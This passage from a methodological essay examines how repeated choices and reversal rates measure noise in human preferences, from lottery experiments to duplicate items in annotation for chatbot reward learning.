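In the published counts, students who chose a mixture had given the same answer all four times in 61% of cases. In the 716 cases where a student had changed an answer, they chose a mixture only 51% of the time. In the other half, they turned down a free mixture, so it is hard to see those reversals as deliberate. One possible defence, which Agranov and Ortoleva raise about their own distant repeats, is that students who don't know how often a question will return can't plan how to divide their answers.

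People who reversed more often in the first part also tended to choose more mixtures in the second, with a correlation of 0.78. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this to near-ties, which they say encourage both. In their second experiment, they tested the link between near-ties and chosen mixtures directly by offering 225 people a free coin flip on the same 37 pairs, and again after halving all the payments, which should bring the two lotteries closer in utility. The share of coin flips rose from 4.7% to 5.5%, a small change in the predicted direction.

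In the third experiment, 221 people could let a coin decide at a cost of 0, 10, 30 or 50 pence. They took the free coin 11.9% of the time and the costly one 4.5% of the time. The 4.5% is a share of opportunities, whereas the 29% that Agranov and Ortoleva report is a share of people. The comparable figure here is 25%, since 56 of the 221 people paid for a coin at least once. Both experiments therefore suggest that about a quarter of people will pay to randomize on some occasion, though they rarely do it.

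The participants' own explanations differed much more. In the third experiment, the repeats were spread out and unannounced. Afterward, most people said they had noticed them, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Only 10 people mentioned hedging.

I think both groups can be right, because they have shown different things. Agranov and Ortoleva have good evidence that many people deliberately split their answers when they know the same question is about to be repeated. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have good evidence that when repeats are unannounced and far apart, reversals depend on strength of preference and mostly don't come from a deliberate choice to mix answers. Announced repeats in a row are therefore a poor way to estimate β.

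### Where the logit rule fails

The logit rule still has trouble with dominated options, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, 45% of students changed their answer across distant repeats of one hard pair, whose average payouts differ by 5.5 tokens. If people cared only about average payouts, the logit rule would predict that about 49% of students would change their answer on a pair that differs by 5 tokens. But none of the 80 students changed their answer when choosing between 103 and 98 tokens. In Zurich, 4 of 103 students did.

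Changing tastes explain this better. If a person's aversion to risk varies between occasions, their ranking of two lotteries close in value can easily reverse, but a dominated lottery is still worse every time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point to such models, which also predict more reversals for near-ties in general. A researcher who fits a logit model should leave dominated pairs out of the estimate of β and use them only to detect trembles.

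### Errors that repeat themselves

A person who makes the same mistake every time never reverses. Birnbaum describes an earlier experiment in which 22 people answered each question 60 times. Some questions included a dominated gamble, and two people chose it 60 times out of 60. Their answers to 720 other questions were almost perfectly consistent. A researcher who looked only at reversals would conclude that these two made practically no errors.

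In the newer experiment, Birnbaum asked 220 students twice to choose between a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8, depending on the colour of a marble, and one that paid $8 for any colour. The first gamble never pays less than the second, yet 34 students chose the sure $8 both times, 41 switched and 145 chose the better gamble both times. Under the true-and-error model, the estimated error rate e is 0.10, and an estimated 18% of students truly preferred the sure $8.

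We can divide the errors without any model. Let E be the share of all answers that are wrong and W the share of people who are wrong both times. Each person who switches gives one wrong answer out of two, so

E = W + r/2

Here E is 25%, W is 15% and r/2 is 9%, after rounding. Only the 9% appears in the reversal rate. The 34 students who were wrong twice gave 68 of the 109 wrong answers but produced no reversals. Some of them may have made two random mistakes, but if all the errors had been random and equally likely for everyone, we would expect only about 14 students to be wrong twice.

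Birnbaum suspected that these students were looking for a safe option without comparing the payments, and the results support him. Among the 89 students who usually chose sure amounts in other questions, an estimated 45% truly preferred the sure $8, compared with 3% of the rest. When the sure $8 was the better option, against a gamble paying $4, $4 or $2, the estimated share of all students who preferred the worse option fell from 18% to 7%.

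Selecting the most consistent people doesn't remove errors that leave no reversal. When Birnbaum raised the self-consistency required for inclusion, the estimated rate of true violations on the two questions where the safer gamble was worse rose from 38% to between 42% and 51%.

### Presenting the same stimulus twice

Psychophysicists, who study how people perceive physical stimuli, use a double-pass method to separate random from systematic error. In a typical task, an observer decides whether a faint signal is present in a noisy sound or image. The experimenter saves the exact noise used on each trial and later presents the identical stimulus again, so any change of answer must come from the observer. Standard references include Green (1964), *Consistency of Auditory Detection Judgments*, and Burgess and Colborne (1988), *Visual Signal Detection*.

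Suppose the observer says "signal" half the time and reverses on 25% of identical trials. If all the variation is normally distributed, the formula from the probit version, ρ = cos(πr), gives a correlation of 0.71 between the observer's two impressions of the same stimulus. About 29% of the variance is therefore random noise inside the observer, and the other 71% comes from the stimulus and the observer's stable way of using it.

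The added noise may happen to resemble the signal, so an answer that is wrong both times isn't always the observer's fault. The experimenter knows exactly what was in the stimulus and can calculate the best possible answer for each trial. An observer's departure from that answer is a systematic error if it is the same both times and a random error if it changes. Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) also repeat identical stimuli to separate the two kinds of error.

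We usually can't calculate a best answer for preferences. If someone prefers the shorter of two essays both times, we can't tell whether she values brevity or didn't bother to read the longer one. A comparison with a dominated option does have a right answer, but a person may make different systematic errors on comparisons without one.

### What β absorbs in reward learning

A reward learner often has to explain both errors that cause reversals and errors that don't with one parameter, β. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a fixed β treats every departure from the underlying reward as uniform random noise. Their example is the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. Most people pick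 the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. An annotator who makes this mistake both times the question is asked has a self-consistency of 100% on it.

If we treat the pairs of answers from the 100 people in Birnbaum's example as one annotator's answers to 100 comparisons, each with a utility difference of 1 in favour of A, the reversal rate of 0.20 gives β = 2.06. If we know that A is always right, as in the calibration tasks of Ghosal and colleagues, we can count all the errors. The annotator is wrong 25% of the time, which gives β = ln 3 = 1.10. The estimate from repeats is nearly twice as high because it leaves out the systematic errors.

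A learner with β = 2.06 would treat two matching answers as evidence of about 62 to 1 for the chosen option. But the annotator is right both times on 65 comparisons and wrong both times on 15, so the odds are only 4.3 to 1. Even β = 1.10 implies 9 to 1, because the logit rule treats the errors in the two answers as independent.

Lowering β makes a learner less confident, but any positive β still counts an answer as evidence for the option the person chose. If most annotators share a bias, the learner will eventually adopt it. Horter and colleagues simulate this case with training data in which the biased response wins three comparisons out of four. Their remedy is to give each answer its own β,

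β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − h)))

where h is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias affected the answer, and k and θ are constants that they tune on separate data. Answers that look biased then have little influence, and Horter and colleagues report that the trained model picks the unbiased response more often. The improvement depends on a judge that can recognize the bias, which is information that no number of repeats from the same annotator could supply.

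## Memory, anchoring and change between the two presentations

To convert a reversal rate into |x|, we assume that the second answer is drawn independently of the first, with the same p. If a person remembers her first answer or feels committed to it, she usually reverses too rarely, and the estimate of β is too high. If her preference changes between the two presentations, she reverses too often, and the estimate is too low. These errors can cancel, so a plausible reversal rate does not show that both are absent.

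### Copying the first answer

Suppose the woman with lotteries A and B remembers her first answer on a share c of repeats and gives it again. On the other repeats she chooses afresh. A copied answer never differs from the original, so her expected reversal rate is

r = (1 − c) × 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and c = 0.4, r falls from 0.32 to 0.19 and |x| rises from 1.39 to 2.12. She seems to favour her usual lottery by 8 to 1 when the true odds are 4 to 1. A researcher who knew the utility difference D would overestimate her β by about half. The table shows how the same amount of copying affects other comparisons.

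| True choice probability | True scaled difference | Reversal rate without copying | Reversal rate with c = 0.4 | Calculated scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 1.55 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.320 | 0.192 | 2.12 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 3.50 |

Copying distorts near-ties most. Someone with no preference seems to favour one option by more than 4 to 1. Copying also distorts the ratios between scaled differences, which normally avoid the problem of units. The true scaled difference at p = 0.8 is 3.4 times the one at p = 0.6, but the calculated ratio is only 1.4.

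In pooled data, copying looks like a difference in taste. If everyone has p = 0.8, two people disagree 32% of the time. If copying lowers the reversal rate to 19%, the formula Var(p) = (d − r)/2 gives a standard deviation of 0.25 in the choice probabilities, even though everyone has the same p.

If we knew c, we could divide the observed rate by 1 − c. We could estimate c by comparing repeats after a short gap with repeats after a gap so long that nobody remembers. Rates of 0.19 and 0.32 would give c = 1 − 0.19/0.32 ≈ 0.4. But a gradual change in taste also raises the rate after a long gap, so the effect of distance that Spicer and colleagues found is hard to interpret.

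Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, point out that someone who recognises a question may try to be consistent or may look for variety. If the woman deliberately switches on a tenth of repeats and chooses afresh on the rest, r rises from 0.32 to 0.39 and the estimate of |x| falls from 1.39 to 1.03. An average over people can hide both habits. Wilcox concedes that in his own test, people who tend to stick with the same kind of choice could offset people who tend to alternate.

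### Does choosing an option make it more attractive?

The woman's first answer might also change how much she values the lotteries. Once she has picked A, she may dwell on its merits and want it more. Psychologists have studied this possibility since Brehm's free-choice experiment of 1956. In this design, participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's rating falls, which psychologists long took as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

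Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the ratings would move apart even if preferences stayed the same. Suppose each item is worth either 4 or 6 to a person, with equal probability, and each of her ratings is randomly one point too high or too low. The experimenter selects two items that the person rated 5. Each is equally likely to be a 4 that she overrated or a 6 that she underrated. Half the time their values differ, and then she chooses the 6. On average, the chosen item is therefore worth 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. Her second ratings will have the same averages, so the gap between the ratings grows from zero to one point even though the items' values to her haven't changed.

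Chen and Risen proved that this happens under fairly general conditions when ratings are noisy and choices partly follow preferences. They also found the pattern when people gave both ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused it. A researcher therefore has to compare the usual order with this one and count only the difference as an effect of choosing.

The objection also applies to repeats. If the woman picks A twice, her first choice may have made A more attractive, or she may have preferred A all along. Selecting which answers to repeat can also distort r directly. With p = 0.8, she reverses on 32% of all repeats, but on 80% of repeats where she first picked B and 20% where she first picked A. A researcher who repeats only the answers that look suspicious will therefore greatly overestimate the noise. The researcher should decide which comparisons to repeat before looking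 at the answers.

If choosing really does change the valuation, the effect on β is similar to that of copying. Suppose her first choice moves the log-odds by 0.5 towards the lottery she picked. After picking A, she picks it again with probability 0.87, and after picking B she switches to A with probability 0.71. Her reversal rate is

0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.25

which converts to an |x| of 1.78 instead of 1.39.

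### Choice blindness

Choice blindness experiments avoid Chen and Risen's objection, because the experimenter decides at random which option the person will believe she chose. In the first, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of two faces and then secretly swapped their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. In a follow-up experiment by the same group, the swapped preferences carried over into later choices. These results are better evidence than those of the free-choice experiments that a past choice, or the belief in one, can influence the next.

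Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on the kind of comparison people make when labeling data for reward learning. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset. Participants saw the two replies side by side and picked the better one. For half the pairs, they then had to justify their choice. The justification page appeared 0.8 seconds later and showed one reply, under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice. For four of the 20 pairs, this was the reply the participant had rejected.

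Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none. Nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so 30 people gave no sign of having noticed.

The result shows that people will often accept the wrong text as their own choice almost immediately after choosing. It is weaker evidence that they had forgotten what they chose. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the reply shown was not the one they had selected, so anyone who noticed but trusted the page, or didn't want to complain, was counted as not noticing. Some participants who raised no objection gave reasons that fitted their original choice and not the reply shown, which suggests that they remembered something about that choice.

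We also can't use the result to estimate c, because Wu never asked anyone to make the same comparison again. A repeat shows both replies together, so people are more likely to recognise their earlier choice than when they see a single unlabelled reply. Wu's participants may also have had weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs. When experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, those people noticed a third to a half of the changes. Annotators may well copy few of their earlier answers to unfamiliar texts, but we would need a study with actual repeats to establish this.

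### When the preference changes

Now suppose the woman remembers nothing, but her choice probability drifts, as in the earlier example with two rounds. If it moves from p1 at the first presentation to p2 at the second, then

r = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)

If p falls from 0.8 to 0.6, she changes from A to B with probability 0.32 and from B to A with probability 0.12, so r = 0.44. This converts to |x| = 0.72, while the true values are 1.39 and 0.41, which average 0.90. If p had stayed at 0.8, the expected reversal rate would have been 0.32, and if it had stayed at 0.6, 0.48. r equals the average of these two rates plus (p1 − p2)², so any change in p raises r above that average.

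Subtracting the probability of a B-to-A change from that of an A-to-B change gives

p1(1 − p2) − p2(1 − p1) = p1 − p2

If p stays constant, changes in the two directions are equally likely, and this gives us a symmetry test. Let n(AB) and n(BA) be the numbers of changes in each direction over many independent repeats. Then

z = (n(AB) − n(BA))/√(n(AB) + n(BA))

has roughly a standard normal distribution if p is constant. Statisticians know this as McNemar's test. In 200 repeats with the probabilities above, we would expect 64 changes from A to B and 24 from B to A, so z is 4.3 and we can reject a constant p. Under the logit rule, ln(n(AB)/n(BA)) also estimates how far x has fallen. Here it is 0.98, the difference between 1.39 and 0.41.

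When a researcher pools different pairs, A has to refer to the same kind of option in each, such as the safer lottery. If the labels are arbitrary, a general shift towards caution will produce A-to-B changes in some pairs and B-to-A changes in others, and the test won't detect it. It also won't detect a change if half of the participants become more cautious and the other half less so.

The test can't detect copying, because copying reduces both kinds of change by the same factor. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) uses two hypothetical sets of 100 repeats to show that constancy and independence are separate conditions.

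| Example | A, then A | A, then B | B, then A | B, then B | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant but not independent | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Independent but not constant | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 | 0.44 |

In the top row, 40% of answers favour A at each presentation, and the symmetry test shows no change. But only 20% of answers reverse, whereas 48% would if the two answers were independent. People copying their first answer could explain the gap, and so could stable differences between people if each pair of answers comes from a different person. In the bottom row, the share choosing A drops from 40% to 20%. The number of people who chose A twice is exactly what independence predicts, 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8, but the symmetry test detects the drop (z = 3.0).

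Commitment can also produce a small imbalance. In the earlier example, where the first choice moves the log-odds by 0.5, the woman changes from A to B on 11% of repeats and from B to A on 14%. Her initial choices of B go against her usual preference and are less stable, so she chooses A more often the second time. A researcher might mistake this for an outside influence favouring A.

### Swapping the sides

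People may prefer an option because of where it appears. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

Suppose the woman has no preference between two options but picks the one on the right 80% of the time. If each option stays on the same side, her reversal rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and we would wrongly conclude that she favours one of them by 4 to 1. If the options swap sides, picking the same side twice counts as a reversal, and her rate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the researcher swaps the sides on half of the repeats, her average reversal rate is 0.50, which correctly gives |x| = 0.

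When two options differ in utility, position bias adds to the log-odds of choosing A if A is on the favoured side and subtracts from them if A is on the other side. The table shows the result for x = 1.39 and a position bias of 0.5.

| Position of A | Reversal rate | Calculated scaled difference |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured side both times | 0.23 | 1.89 |
| Other side both times | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Swapped between presentations | 0.35 | 1.25 |
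| Random at each presentation | 0.33 | 1.31 |

Swapping the sides turns a stable habit of favoring one side into reversals, which makes the estimate of |x| a little too low. This is still safer than keeping the sides fixed, where the error can be large and in either direction.

Researchers can also use swapped repeats to estimate the position bias. When the sides change, a person who reverses her choice has picked the same side twice. In this example, she picks the favoured side twice on 25% of repeats and the other side twice on 9%. The position bias is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of these rates, which is 2.7, so the bias is 0.5. Under the logit rule, the utility difference cancels out of the ratio, so researchers can combine data from many pairs as long as the bias is the same in each. The researcher has to record the side of each option. She should also randomize which side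 A appears on first, because otherwise position bias will look like a change of preference in the symmetry test.

### The dispute over independence

Researchers disagree about how far real choices depart from constant p and independent answers. The dispute began with an experiment by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who repeated Tversky's study with new participants and additional gambles. Each of 18 people made 800 choices in one session. They saw 30 pairs of gambles 20 times each, with 200 filler choices mixed in. The researchers tested whether people's preferences formed consistent rankings, treating the 20 answers to each pair as independent draws with the same p, and found little evidence against such rankings.

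Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, checked that assumption on the ten pairs modelled on Tversky's gambles. He counted how many of the ten answers differed between every two rounds. If the answers are independent and p is constant, it doesn't matter which round an answer came from. Birnbaum therefore shuffled each pair's 20 answers among the rounds 100,000 times to see how unusual the real order was.

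He measured the variance of the reversal counts, which is large if a person answers almost identically in some rounds and very differently in others. He also measured the correlation between the number of reversals and the distance between rounds. Of the 18 people, four had a variance that was significantly too high and six had a significant correlation, when we would expect about one of each by chance. Eight people had at least one significant result.

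Cha and colleagues, who include Regenwetter, replied that the data passed an existing test of independence by Smith and Batchelder. For each pair, the test counts how often the answer changes from one presentation to the next. If answers are independent and p is the probability of choosing a given gamble, 20 presentations should produce an average of 19 × 2p(1 − p) changes. The test rejected independence in about 3% of 540 cases, fewer than the 5% they expected by chance. Cha and colleagues also found that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests depended on the choice probabilities and even on which gamble he coded as 1. In their simulations, however, tests with a nominal rate of 5% had actual rates between 4.2% and 6.4%, too close to 5% to explain Birnbaum's results.

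The 3% figure is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the test rarely rejects independence when a person has a clear favourite. Suppose someone picks one gamble in 16 of 20 presentations. The test rejects independence only if she changes her answer at most twice, which would happen by chance in only 0.4% of the possible orders of her answers. If she picks the same gamble 18 times or more, the test can never reject. Many pairs must have had a clear favourite, since participants reversed only 20% of their choices between rounds on average, according to figures Birnbaum published in 2013.

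Cha and colleagues also objected that no participant failed either of Birnbaum's tests in all three sets of gambles, although the sets were mixed in the same session. One set had prizes such as books and coffee, which should be easier to remember than sums of money, but it did not produce more failures. Birnbaum answered that 20 rounds are too few to expect a significant result for the same person in every set. Across the three sets, 42 of 54 correlations between reversals and distance were positive, compared with about 27 expected by chance. When he combined the sets, 17 of 18 people had a positive correlation.

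Birnbaum has the stronger case on the basic question. Reversals become more common the further apart the two presentations are, as Spicer and colleagues also found. But Cha and colleagues are right that many small departures from independence might have little effect on a test of rankings.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) found much larger departures in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*. They tested 136 people over several blocks of choices and presented each question twice per block. Most people violated the assumptions. Eighteen people reversed their answers to all 20 questions between one block and another. If answers were independent, the chance of a complete reversal between a given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million.

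These people had probably changed how they chose between gambles rather than made 20 separate mistakes. Birnbaum gives an example with three gambles that pay $100 with probability 0.50, $92 with probability 0.58 and $84 with probability 0.66. In one model of risky choice, a moderate change in how a person weighs probabilities reverses her ranking of the three, and so reverses all three pairwise choices together. If 20 answers all depend on one such change, they give little more information than a single answer. Treating them as 20 independent repeats makes the confidence interval for r far too narrow.

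The measured reversal rate therefore depends on which presentations a researcher compares. In another of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, a person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks. She picks A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other 12. Her reversal rate is zero within blocks and 51% between them. Birnbaum assumes that preferences stay constant within a block, attributes reversals within blocks to error, and compares blocks to detect changes in preference. This method requires repeats that are close together, which makes people more likely to copy their earlier answers.

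### Countermeasures and their costs

The obvious way to reduce the effect of memory is to separate the two presentations of a pair. Regenwetter and colleagues left at least 23 other choices between them. Wilcox left about 50 and added a short survey as a break. He assumed that people carried no memory across that gap. This is untested, but he argues that any influence of earlier choices should be strongest after one or two trials. A gap of a day or more gives preferences more time to change, and some participants won't return.

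Using several gaps between the two presentations helps distinguish forgetting from a change in preference. If r rises over the first few minutes and then stays level, forgetting is the likely reason. If it keeps rising from one day to the next, a change in preference is more likely. This pattern is only suggestive, since people may also forget slowly.

Filler items like Tversky's also reduce the influence of memory, but they take time. The 200 fillers in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues took up a quarter of the session. Using a quarter of the questions as fillers instead of repeats raises the standard error of r by about 15%, while lengthening the session to fit the fillers increases fatigue and practice. Fillers take no extra time if they are comparisons the researcher needs anyway. Regenwetter and colleagues did this in part by mixing their three sets of gambles, so that each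 set separated the repeats in the others.

A researcher can also disguise the second copy, for example by changing the colours in a picture of a lottery or writing a chance of 1/4 as 25%. But the disguise may change D, because someone who finds percentages easier to understand than fractions may value the same lottery differently. To check for this, the researcher can randomize which version comes first and apply the symmetry test to the two versions instead of the two times. Texts are hard to disguise because rewording a reply changes what people are supposed to judge.

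Swapping the sides makes it harder to copy an answer by remembering only its position. Someone who remembers picking the left-hand option and picks the left again will now reverse their choice, so this type of memory raises r instead of lowering it and looks the same as position bias. The researcher can keep the sides unchanged on half of the repeats to see how much difference the swap makes, but each condition then gets only half of the repeats.

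Finally, the researcher can ask people whether they recognised a comparison. Suppose the reversal rate is 0.10 for repeats that people recognised and 0.30 for the others. If the comparisons were equally difficult, people copied their first answer on two-thirds of the repeats they recognised. But people may be more likely to recognise a comparison on which they had a strong preference, and such comparisons have a low reversal rate even without copying. Comparing people who recognised a given pair with people who didn't removes part of this problem.

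The question also alerts people to the repeats, and they may then try to remember their answers. A researcher can avoid this by asking at the end of the session. In Wu's experiment, the final questionnaire identified nine people who had raised no objection earlier. Some people will claim to have recognised comparisons they never saw, so the list should include a few new ones to measure how often this happens.

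## Duplicate items in annotation work

Companies that train chatbots pay people to compare, rate or label replies, often thousands at a time. A duplicate item is a question shown to the same annotator twice. It works like a repeated lottery choice and requires only one extra answer. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same person rarely judges the same output twice in the most widely used preference datasets. Some published figures that look like self-consistency rates come from items that were similar rather than identical.

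### How a duplicate check runs

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. The project manager draws them at random and shows them again in a later session, or after at least 20 other items if there is only one session. If the content varies a lot, she draws some from each type of content. In the paper's example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 annotations and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

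The manager hides the earlier answer and gives no sign that the item is a repeat. She also has to store the original replies, because a chatbot asked the same question again will usually write a different reply, and the annotator would then be making a new comparison.

They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch many people who answer at random, but not enough to rank the others. An annotator whose true reversal rate is 0.20 should reverse about four times in 20 repeats. The standard error on that rate is 0.09, so a measured rate of 0.10 or 0.30 would be unsurprising.

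The manager checks whether the annotator gives the same answer both times, whether the task is choosing between two replies or labeling posts as hateful or not hateful. For the labels, we can use the same conversion, with x as the log-odds of answering "hateful".

Ratings can change without a change in preference. Suppose an annotator scores one reply 80 and another 60, and a week later scores them 60 and 40. Both scores have fallen by 20 points, but she still prefers the first reply. To find a reversal in ratings, we have to check whether two items that she rated on both occasions changed order.

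To measure noise, the question also has to stay the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 5. In a second round, they rated the same pairs separately for similarity of meaning and of form. One pair scored 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. An annotator who gives these three scores is answering three different questions, so the differences between them don't show that she is inconsistent.

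Annotation projects use several other checks that people sometimes confuse with duplicates.

| Check | What the manager compares the answer with | What an annotator can do and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate item | The annotator's own earlier answer | Make the same mistake twice |
| Attention check | An instruction in the question, such as "choose B here" | Read the instruction but judge the real items carelessly |
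| Item with a known answer | The correct answer | Answer easy questions well and guess on the close ones |
| Overlap between annotators | Other people's answers | Share a common bias |

Overlap can also fail a careful annotator with unusual tastes, whereas a duplicate check doesn't penalize her.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

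κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

Here a is the share of repeats with matching answers, and e is the share that would match if the two answers were unrelated but the annotator still used each label as often as she does. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

Suppose an annotator gives matching labels on 90% of repeated posts. If she calls 10% of the posts hateful each time, e = 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and

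κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If she calls half of them hateful, e is 0.5 and κ is 0.80. Her reversal rate is 0.10 in both cases. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of posts in the batch as well as on how often she changes her answer.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is useful when one label is rare. An annotator who ignores the posts and calls a random tenth of them hateful on each pass will match her own labels on 82% of repeats, which looks respectable, but her kappa is zero. Converting her raw reversal rate of 0.18 would give |x| = 2.20, wrongly implying that she had a fairly clear opinion about every post.

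The logit conversion still needs the raw reversal rate. The formula r = 2p(1 − p) already accounts for matches that occur by chance, since a rate of 0.5 converts to |x| = 0. Using 1 − κ as the reversal rate would correct for chance twice. For the annotator with κ = 0.80, this would give |x| = 2.06 instead of 2.89. For κ = 0.44, it would give a rate of 0.56, for which the formula has no solution.

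If a study reports only kappa, we can recover the reversal rate as long as we know e:

r = (1 − κ)(1 − e)

When people compare two replies, the labels A and B are usually arbitrary, so each is chosen about half the time. This makes e close to 0.5 and κ about 1 − 2r. For example, a self-consistency of 68% (r = 0.32) corresponds to a κ of 0.36.

### Judging chatbot replies again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test with true repeats. People recruited online compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both replies, one with access to facts about the person and one without. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

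Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same stored pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 repeat judgments. The table converts the rates into scaled differences. For now, it counts a repeat as a reversal whenever the participant did not favour the same reply again.

| First answer | Same side on repeat | Reversal rate | Scaled difference, absolute value | 95% interval |
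|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.26 | 1.70 | 0.95 to 2.37 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0 to 1.73 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.77 to 1.91 |

The overall rate corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 for the usual choice, the same as in our example of the woman with the two lotteries. The interval for these odds runs from about 2 to 1 to nearly 7 to 1. It treats the 75 judgments as independent, but they came from only ten people, some of whom may be much more consistent than others. If the results of any two repeats by the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, the 75 judgments give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval for |x| widens to between 0.5 and 2.0.

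Ties could change the estimate even more. The 46 strong and 29 slight preferences add up to 75, so none of the first answers was a tie, but a second answer could be. A change from "A slightly better" to "about the same" is a mismatch but not a reversal. The paper doesn't report how many of the 24 mismatches were of this kind.

In the main data, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. If 13 of the 24 mismatches were ties, which would be a similar share of the 75 repeats, only 11 of the remaining 62 repeats were reversals. The reversal rate would then be 0.18, and the odds about 9 to 1. The reversal rate is therefore at most 0.32, and we can't conclude that people judge chatbot replies less consistently than they choose between lotteries. But leaving out ties removes the comparisons that people found closest. A study that allows ties should report how many repeats matched, reversed or involved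 a tie.

Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, as we would expect if reversals depend on strength of preference. But the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of 11, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers treated it as real and tested their models only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. This probably removes some noise, but it also makes the test easier because it drops the close comparisons.

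They then describe their model's accuracy of 72.8% on those pairs as approaching the self-consistency of 73.9%. But self-consistency can understate the highest accuracy a model could reach, because it compares two noisy answers, while accuracy compares a model's prediction with only one. If every strong preference had a reversal rate of 0.26, a model that always predicted the person's usual choice would be right 84.6% of the time. The limit would be 73.9% only if people were completely certain about some pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. The true limit is probably between these two figures, so the model may have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

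The researchers had also screened the pairs, keeping for each participant the 15 out of 100 in which the two replies seemed to differ most because of the personal facts. Ordinary pairs may be more alike and produce more reversals.

### Identical items and similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from chatbots. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar texts that the same person had rated, and they called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

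Neither figure is a reversal rate, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. The 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of similar requests, and in four of the seven, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. In one of those four pairs, the first request is for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second is for a description of the same abuse over several days, including the cat's injuries. A person who rates the second request 20 points higher is making a sensible distinction. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

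Each of the other three pairs contains two wordings of the same request. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise reactor power by changing boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

These differences may come from the wording or from noise. For the reactor requests, the average rating was 15 points higher for the first wording, so the wording probably mattered. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software had nearly the same average rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Some people may have rated one wording higher and others the other because of how each was phrased, or they may have been inconsistent. To find out, we would need to show people the same wording twice.

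PRISM contains identical items. The researchers found that in 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, reply and chatbot were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The 44 cases prove that large changes happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so every case is inconsistent by construction. Estimating the rate would also require the number of identical items whose scores differed by less than 15 points, which the paper doesn't give. An appendix reports a difference of 15 points or more in 55% of 26,582 pairs at the highest level of similarity, but these pairs appear to be matched only on their prompts. If so, they include different replies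 to the same prompt, and people should give a good reply and a bad one different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion about the item. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot, for example by treating a neutral answer about Kanye West as balanced one time and evasive the next. They attributed four cases to mistakes, such as not reading the reply, and one to a real but unsettled view.

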